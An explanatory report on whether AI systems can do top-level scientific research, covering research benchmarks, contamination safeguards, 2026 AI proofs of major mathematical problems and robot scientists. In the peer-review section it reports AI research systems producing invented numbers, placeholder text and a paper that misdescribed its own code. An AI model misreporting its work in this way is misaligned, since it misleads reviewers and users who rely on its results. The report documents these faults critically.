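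| The copies can work separately or together | A group of copies completes a large project faster than a single copy, without a loss of quality |

Computing capacity and speed are the easiest of these to check. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is the hardest, because laureates have no common level of intelligence and some owe a good deal to luck. Amodei's examples, which include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, help a little. AI had clearly proved unsolved theorems by late 2026, but critics may never agree on whether it has written an extremely good novel.

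The definition is less demanding than Kitano's challenge in one important respect. Powerful AI completes tasks that it "can be given", so it could meet the definition even if people chose every research question.

In other respects the definition requires far more than a Nobel Prize does, since no laureate is better than the most capable people at everything one can do on a computer. A system with that much skill would be close to the top of Morris and colleagues' scale, where an AI outperforms everybody. Powerful AI is therefore a poor milestone before superintelligence, because the two might arrive at almost the same time.

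### Could an AI find its own questions?

Several laureates think the part still left to humans is the most important. Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, told Grove that a scientist also has to recognise which findings are worthwhile and show how they will change science. Some people have come very close to a prize-winning discovery without seeing its importance. Hell compared them to the Vikings, who reached America long before Columbus but did not change the world. Yaghi expects that as AI makes answers plentiful, asking the right questions will become harder than answering them.

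Hell's standard is reasonable, but people often fail it too. Prizes take decades partly because even experts can't immediately tell what a discovery will lead to. An AI should have to give a good reason for pursuing a result, as a scientist does in a grant application, but it shouldn't have to predict the result's importance correctly.

The AI researcher Yolanda Gil thinks an AI scientist would need "meta-reasoning", the ability to evaluate and change its own reasoning. It could then judge which experiments would be most informative and revise its theories when the results came in. In October 2025 Gil told Scientific American that language models were taking attention away from research on such abilities, and that Nobel-worthy discoveries would be far off if this continued.

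Ross King, who helps organise the Nobel Turing Challenge, agrees that there are obstacles but thinks AI will almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes. Sam Rodriques, the head of the research laboratory FutureHouse, expects AI to progress from helping with specific tasks to developing its own hypotheses, and eventually to asking its own questions. These are predictions by people who work on building such systems, so the sketchbook case is better evidence against Gil's view of language models. The model discarded two false leads and suggested how to check its answer, which is a modest form of what Gil described, but it did not have to decide whether the question was worth asking.

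Subbarao Kambhampati objects that an AI has no experience of the world from which to draw original questions. But James Zou and his colleagues at Stanford University built an AI system and gave it a published paper and the accompanying genetic data. The system found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell as they die, an idea the original researchers had not explored. So an AI can find something new to ask without having lived in the world, at least when people have already decided what to measure. Researchers are also connecting AI to robots, which could let it collect its own observations.

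King partly agrees with Kambhampati, saying that a language model "doesn't even know what it's doing is science". It is unclear how much this matters, since AlphaFold2 doesn't know that either.

The physicist Duncan Haldane, a 2016 laureate, raised a different doubt with Kumar. The best discoveries are often accidents, and he thinks it is unclear whether AI can make that kind of discovery. Kitano describes one such accident, in which an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film. Shirakawa saw that the film was interesting, improved the method, and later shared the 2000 chemistry prize for plastics that conduct electricity. Kitano treats the mistake as a random search outside the normal range, which an automated laboratory could carry out on purpose by trying extreme quantities. That would reproduce the intern's mistake, but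 the AI would also have to notice, as Shirakawa did, that a failed experiment had made something worth studying.

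## How is the ability to do research alone tested?

No standard test measures whether an AI would notice that a failed experiment had produced something worth studying. Researchers test narrower abilities. They check whether an agent can carry out a project someone else specified, solve a very hard problem, write a paper reviewers would accept, or reach the same conclusion as a published study.

### Whole projects and single steps

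The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, compares agents on more than 2,400 research problems, which cover searching the literature, writing and running code, analysing data and completing whole projects. The whole projects are all in computer science, where an agent can run its experiments without a laboratory. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) reported results for 57 agents in *AstaBench*.

Each of the 40 hardest projects starts from a detailed brief. For example, the brief for a project on extracting details of patients' medication from clinical text gives the hypothesis, the methods to compare and the measurements to make. The agent must write the code, run the experiment, analyse the results and report them. An AI judge then checks the report, the code and the output files for evidence of each of 8 to 17 requirements. A claim in the report doesn't count if the code doesn't support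 it.

The best agents completed up to about 70% of the steps, but no agent finished more than 5% of the projects. On the hardest set, the best agent finished 3%, or about one project in 40. Bragg and colleagues explain the gap by calculating how errors compound. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps at 70% each, that is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

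| Success at each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

So a small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to long projects. The formula is only approximate, because errors tend to cluster. For example, an agent that can't load a required model will fail every requirement that involves it. When errors cluster in some projects, more of the others are free of errors than the formula predicts. Agents can also repair their mistakes.

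Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% across all the problems, up from 53.0% for the best agent of 2025. Claude also led on whole projects, though another Claude model judges those. Ai2 had switched to a newer judge that is better at catching invented results and placeholder code.

In September, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University reported on their own agent, Qiushi Engine, which ran on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* reports that the agent met 416 of 507 requirements (82%) but completed only four of the 40 hard projects. With 82% success per requirement and an average of 12.7 requirements per project, the formula predicts that 8% of projects would be completed, close to the actual 10%. Each project took nearly ten hours on average and cost about $15. The agent often left out repeated runs, which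 researchers need to tell a real improvement from luck. It also skipped ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes.

Counting only perfect projects is harsh, because a project that meets 11 of 12 requirements may still be useful, and many papers by people lack an ablation study. But the test is also easier in a more important way, because the brief already contains the hypothesis and most of the experimental design.

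Two tests from other fields suggest how much that help matters. Edison Scientific (2026) gives agents the raw data from published biology papers and compares their output with the original results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score in October 2026, 0.523 out of 1. In Scale Labs' *DrugDiscoveryBench* (2026), agents tended to drop a constraint or skip a step during long tasks. When the researchers reran the unsolved tasks with an expert's step-by-step method as a hint, the number of tasks that at least one agent had solved rose to 80 of 82, which means much of the difficulty was in working out what to do.

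### FrontierMath

Some extremely hard mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check in seconds. Epoch AI built FrontierMath from such problems and released it in November 2024 with 300 unpublished ones. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. As models improved, Epoch AI added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, in July 2025. The problem writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a small piece of research and condensed the result into one question, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

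Tier 4 remained a useful test for 14 months. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it and solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

Some of the earlier failures came from errors in the benchmark, so even a perfect mathematician would have lost marks on the old version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. However, these corrections can't explain most of the rise from 5%.

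A model answers a FrontierMath question by submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. The model doesn't have to prove its answer, so it can get full marks by computing a few cases and guessing the pattern correctly. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

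A score of 97.6% is strong evidence that AI can do technical work that takes a specialist hours or days. It is weaker evidence that AI can do research alone, because a mathematician had already chosen each question, found that it had an answer and made the answer easy to check.

Epoch AI's next test removed some of this help. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

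The drop from 97.6% to 3% has several causes. These problems had defeated mathematicians, many of whom had worked on them for decades. A model also has to write its proof in Lean, which can take more work than finding the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. The budget matters too. GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five problems in extra attempts, most with larger budgets, and all its attempts together cost more than $220,000.

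The 3% also became outdated quickly as a guide to what AI can do. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). (The next section covers what AI has proved.)

Fixed tests are still useful alongside such announcements. As Adamczewski and Bloom report, Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. Companies also often leave out what the work cost and how much mathematicians helped. A benchmark with a published list of problems and a fixed budget provides the success rate, the cost and the amount of human help, though only for the methods it allows.

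### Peer review

The Japanese company Sakana AI tested its research system, the AI Scientist, by having human reviewers judge its papers. Given a broad topic in machine learning, the system proposes ideas and discards those that closely resemble published work. It then writes code, runs experiments, and writes and reviews a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes how the team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI but not which ones.

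One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

This was an achievement for a system that had written every word and run every experiment, but the standard was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Sakana's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked out the most promising results at each stage, although Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, among many others and at a higher total cost.

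Peer review is also an unreliable measure. Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer with human reviewers by "balanced accuracy", which averages how often a reviewer is right about papers that a conference accepted and how often about papers that it rejected. Guessing gives 50%. Both the human reviewers, in a 2021 experiment, and the automated one, on papers from 2025, scored only 66%. The human reviewers were stricter and would have turned down 52% of the accepted papers and let in 17% of the rejected ones, while the AI would have turned down 17% of the accepted papers and let in 52% of the rejected ones. An AI reviewer this lenient is a poor way to measure whether AI-written papers are getting better.

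An independent evaluation of the AI Scientist was much less favourable. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked the system to find ways to make recommendation software use less energy. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One of the others was meant to save energy but used more computing power. The system classed well-known techniques as new ideas, and some of its papers contained invented numbers or placeholders such as "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but were impressed that each paper cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work.

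The 42% figure comes from a test of the early version of the system, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The early version needed a template with working code and some starting ideas from the user. The workshop paper came from a later version that wrote its own code, so the figure doesn't apply to that version.

The later version also has problems, according to teams that built competing systems. *ScientistOne* (2026) found seven confirmed errors in the scores reported in that version's papers, more than for any other system in the comparison. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a paper that claimed to use standard particle physics simulators when the code had only fitted a simple formula to data it had generated itself. Both teams had an interest in finding faults, but such errors are easy to verify in the code. A reviewer who reads only the paper would probably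 miss them.

Experts can referee AI systems' research carefully, but it takes a lot of work. In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not published. Thirty experts refereed 39 solutions by four AI systems, without knowing who had written them, and judged novelty and clarity as well as correctness. Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems. The organisers would have to repeat all this work for each new system.

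### Reproducing and predicting real findings

Another way to test an AI is to see whether it can rediscover something scientists have already found. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives agents the research question from a published paper, and they design and run their own experiments and write down their conclusions. It then compares these with the paper's conclusions and counts both the findings an agent missed and the ones it got wrong. This tests more of the research process than an exam question does, but it treats the published paper as correct, so an agent that found a real mistake in the paper could lose marks.

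Contamination is a serious danger in such a test, because an agent that saw the paper in training can choose experiments that lead to the known result, and its log will look like good research. The most direct solution is to use findings published after the model's training cutoff. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues showed language models pairs of summaries of neuroscience papers published in 2023, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, and human experts 63%. This suggests that much of what scientists find can be predicted from earlier papers, but choosing between two written answers is far easier than thinking of the experiment.

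Test designers have other ways to limit contamination, and each has a weakness:

| Safeguard | Test that uses it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the problems private | FrontierMath | The company that funds the test may have access to them |
| Limit searches to papers from before the test | The Allen Institute's literature tests | The model may have seen later papers in training |
| Use solved problems whose solutions are unpublished | First Proof | There are few of them, and they become public after use |
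| Use open problems | FrontierMath Erdős | Solutions end up in the training data of later models |
| Invent a world with its own laws | *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* | The invented world is much simpler than the real one |

FrontierMath shows how the first safeguard can weaken. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, so it can check whether this access gives OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. A model trained on the solutions would do better on the problems OpenAI could see. The result is reassuring, though with so few problems the difference may be due to chance.

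Sakana's team ran a similar check on its automated reviewer, whose balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from before its training cutoff and 66% on later ones. If the reviewer had relied mostly on memory, its accuracy would have fallen more.

Even solving an open problem doesn't guarantee originality. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everybody had missed, and that experts can take a long time to tell such a change from a new idea. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) uses invented worlds, as ARIA does, and has agents look for the laws of those worlds. It separates wrong laws from cases where the software crashed or the scoring program could not interpret a finished answer. Only a wrong law is evidence of poor scientific reasoning, but crashes also matter to someone who wants an AI to work alone.

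### Choosing questions and judging their importance

None of these tests is a good measure of whether an AI can choose an important question. In most of them, a person supplies the question. The AI Scientist came up with its own ideas, but only within a topic people had set. Workshop reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, not whether it will matter in 20 years.

FrontierMath Erdős is a partial attempt to measure importance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had criticised people for using the whole collection to measure AI's progress, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and turned out to be easy. For the benchmark, he chose about a tenth of the 652 open problems. Each had to be important enough that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom calls the selection "very personal and subjective",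 but he made it before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. A high score would mean that AI can answer questions an expert considers important, but the expert would still have chosen them.

Testing an AI's own judgement of which research is important is harder, because a paper's importance can take decades to become clear. Researchers could ask a model to rank this year's papers and compare its ranking with the opinion of specialists in 2046, but by then nobody would be using the model. Models trained only on old text might avoid this wait. Researchers could show talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, papers from the early 1930s and ask which would turn out to matter, since historians already know the answer. Current models of this kind are probably too weak to choose well, so this test will have to wait for better ones.

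## What has AI proved in mathematics, and how much did people contribute?

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can do top-level research. During 2026, AI went from disproving single conjectures to proving the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. People's contributions ranged from weeks of steering the model to little more than supplying the question.

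Two of the year's first well-known results were disproofs. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim that a certain type of polynomial function can always be reversed. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, a friend had suggested the question. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, since there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at searching through them. Proofs, which have to cover every case rather than supply a single counterexample, followed in large numbers from September.

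### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. For a million it gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498, so the estimate is 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

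√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

For a million, this limit is about 550. Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero, because their positions determine the error. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of these points by 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but there are infinitely many.

Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis since at least 2014, when he graduated from Harvard. He and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. They built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement about a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have:

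1. Construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution.
2. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so the equation has at most *d* solutions.
3. Choose the polynomial so that each solution is a repeated zero, as 2 is in (*x* − 2)³. If each one counts *m* times, there can be at most *d*/*m* solutions, which is a much tighter limit.

Calculus can detect a polynomial's repeated zero, because the derivative is zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the third step fails for them. Alpöge's substitute was a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. In that account, Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding full version. Claude then made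 dozens of advances that amazed him. One was to suggest using √*X* lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts when *X* is a million.

Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. His timeline of the work starts with a result on "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a rival company's AI may also have contributed to the approach.

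This account comes from an employee of the company that sells Claude, who published it the day after the company's shares began trading. He had a commercial reason to praise the model. But he also had a strong personal reason to claim the hardest steps for himself, and he credited them to the model instead, which makes the account more believable.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because he considered the machine-written draft in ordinary language unreadable. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how to check an AI's Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists his four questions, which mathematicians could soon answer for the Riemann proof:

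1. **Is the formal statement the real problem?** People had already written the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled its 175,187 modules and found no errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
3. **Does it prove the theorem as stated?** Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.
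4. **Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Lean had already had one bug that could let a false proof through. Several independently written checkers therefore examined the proof. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions, which are related to the zeta function, to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

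This is better assurance than a human referee can give. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with AI models. Mathematicians can read Masullo's draft, unlike the Lean proof, but they cannot rely on it as they could on the Lean proof.

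Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 40 lines a page, that would fill about 1,900 pages, which specialists could study. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already released a draft explanation of the methods, according to unwire.hk. Alpöge had admitted that his original code was "full of garbage", and he expects somebody to find a much simpler route.

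### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

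People contributed far less to most of these results than Alpöge did to the Riemann proof. They still chose the problems, and mathematicians had already stated each one precisely enough for a model to work on.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. The roughly 400 papers without it depend on human readers to find their mistakes. Even for the papers with Lean code, Buzzard warned in November that nobody had yet run his checks systematically. The results also vary in importance. Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist, argues in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that AI can produce endless correct variations on a theorem that add almost nothing, so journals should ask what is new in a paper and why it matters.

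### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, AI overturned a central assumption of computer science about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* variables, each either true or false. A formula lists conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies all of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

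Better methods reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ, which still grows exponentially. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists proposed about 25 years ago, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas, for some constant *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this with a method whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough. The method is still too slow to settle whether P equals NP.

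Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and are now unsupported. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, so people soon understood it.

Anthropic published its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the company, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This is the clearest case so far of an AI making a major discovery without guidance, although computer scientists had identified the question and its importance long before. Claude has since proved that VP differs from VNP, which settles an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question.

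### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (divided by its density), *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force. Mathematicians had tried for decades to find out whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its velocity becomes infinite after a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blowup would show that the equations sometimes stop describing them.

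Several results in 2026 answered different versions of the question. Some versions set the viscosity *ν* to zero, which turns the equations into Euler's. Some let the mathematician choose a smooth outside force, which makes blowup easier to prove because the force can help drive the flow.

| Date | Equations | Outside force | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Euler | Yes | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster |
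| September | Navier–Stokes | Yes | OpenAI |
| November | Euler | No | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu |
| November | Navier–Stokes | No | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

Alpöge and Buckmaster's September proof extended Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method. As Tao (2026) describes it, the mathematician starts with a known flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, and then a still finer ripple can grow in the same way. AI contributed significantly to the argument, but the broad strategy came from people.

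OpenAI announced its result on the same day. The official description of the Millennium Prize problem accepts a blowup with a smooth force, so this version could count as a solution. The company reportedly spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, but Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed it does not match the written one, so the written proof could contain a mistake even though the Lean proof passes. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that mathematicians have less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof, and that some think it relied on earlier human work more than the company acknowledged.

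The two teams also fell out. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

The November result for Navier–Stokes is stronger because no outside force pushes the fluid. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof's strategy as one of those that mathematicians expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao could follow this outline but thought the paper still needed work to be properly written. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released in late November, according to the Hindustan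 Times, so outsiders could not finish checking it. The corresponding proof for Euler's equations was further along, with both a readable paper and Lean code.

### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory is the basis of physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used the quantum version successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Solving the Millennium Prize problem requires proving this and also proving that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

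On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the first half of the problem for the "pure" theory, which includes the force-carrying particles but no quarks. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof builds on. The mass gap was still open in late November.

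Lean can confirm that every step in such a proof follows, but it does not record where the ideas came from. Experts have to trace the ideas by hand, and a model trained on most of the literature can use a published idea without citing it.

### How autonomous was the work?

People had posed every one of these problems, usually decades earlier. Their other contributions differed greatly.

| Result | People's part | AI's part | Human understanding by early December 2026 |
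|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Choosing the approach and steering the work | Most of the later technical steps | Nobody fully understood it |
| 3-SAT algorithm (Anthropic) | Posing the question | Finding the core algorithm | Researchers had simpler proofs of the result |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Choosing problems, mostly one prompt each | Finding proofs and writing papers | Varied from paper to paper |
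| Navier–Stokes without a force | Developing the general strategy | Much of the proof | The strategy was clear, but not every detail |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory | Earlier results that the proof uses | The proof | Five experts had accepted it |

The 3-SAT algorithm is good evidence that AI can solve the greatest problems without an expert's guidance, because it was both unguided and very important, although comparing Alpöge's proof with OpenAI's manuscripts might suggest that AI can solve only lesser problems alone. It is still unclear whether Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. Anthropic could test this by giving the same model the problem many times, without guidance or access to the published proof. Newer models that had trained on the proof couldn't be used for this test.

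The companies are also spending tens of millions of dollars on computing power to work on these problems, according to Globes. A human mathematician given only a prompt's worth of guidance would normally have far smaller resources, so the companies' successes do not show that AI is a more efficient researcher.

### Why mathematics came first

A mathematical problem can be stated completely in text, and a model can work on it without a laboratory. Training a model by reinforcement learning requires a reliable way to tell successful answers from failures, and in mathematics developers can use a proof checker for this.

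The checker also reduces the compounding errors that ruin long research projects. An agent that succeeds at each step 70% of the time has a 0.002% chance of completing 30 steps in a row. If a checker immediately rejects every wrong step, and the agent can make up to five independent attempts at each one, the chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and the chance of completing all 30 rises to 93%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail every time. Even so, checking and retrying help explain how an unreliable model can produce a very long proof with no mistakes.

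### Credit, and proofs that nobody understands

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but has not decided whether Alpöge can have it. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize's rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. They require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, unwire.hk reports. The institute therefore could not award the prize before late 2028, even if it decided that an AI's contribution did not matter.

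General acceptance may be the easiest condition to meet. Maynard, the Oxford mathematician, gave the proof a 98% or 99% chance of being right, according to the Hindustan Times, though he thinks nobody fully understands it yet. He was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI, according to International Business Times. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians mainly wanted to know why it was true.

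Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. Borrowing an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he said Alpöge had found the book with the proof in a library of every possible book and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari has the stronger argument, because withholding the proof would not have helped anyone understand it, and other people verified and shortened it within days.

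The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further, arguing that such a proof is not mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling that mountaineering. The comparison works if the purpose of mathematics is the understanding that people gain on the way. But mathematicians also use each other's results. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. A later test removed the need for that assumption, but many other theorems still depended on the hypothesis, and they are now proved whether or not anyone understands the proof of the hypothesis itself.

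Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this problem before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians disliked a proof that nobody could check by hand, though most later accepted it. But Appel and Haken had planned the argument themselves and could explain why checking those cases was enough.

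Alpöge can't yet explain the whole of the Riemann proof, but he has promised to write it up properly. Claude tried to explain it in the draft that Alpöge thought too unreadable to publish. Kitano's second goal was an AI that could explain to people how it had made its discoveries and why they mattered, and Claude had made much less progress on explaining this proof than on the proof itself.

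## How far has AI got in the experimental sciences?

AI's results in physics, chemistry and medicine, the subjects with Nobel science prizes, are so far either much smaller or much less certain than its proofs in mathematics. AlphaFold2 helped win one of those prizes, but people directed that project. Some newer systems propose a hypothesis, plan the experiments and interpret the results, and a few also control the robots that do the experiments.

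### Robot scientists

Ross King, one of the organisers of the Nobel Turing Challenge, led the group that built Adam, a robot that studied the genes of baker's yeast. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements, with a probability for each hypothesis. It picked experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them and revised the probabilities. Suppose one of two genes produces an enzyme, and each is equally likely to be the one. Yeast without the first gene has a 90% chance of growing poorly if that gene produces the enzyme, and a 10% chance if the second gene does. If the yeast grows poorly, the odds in favour of the first gene rise from even to nine to one.

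Adam made 12 small discoveries, which King called modest but publishable, according to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds as possible drugs and used the results of each round to choose what to test next. Researchers now call a laboratory that works this way "self-driving" or "closed-loop".

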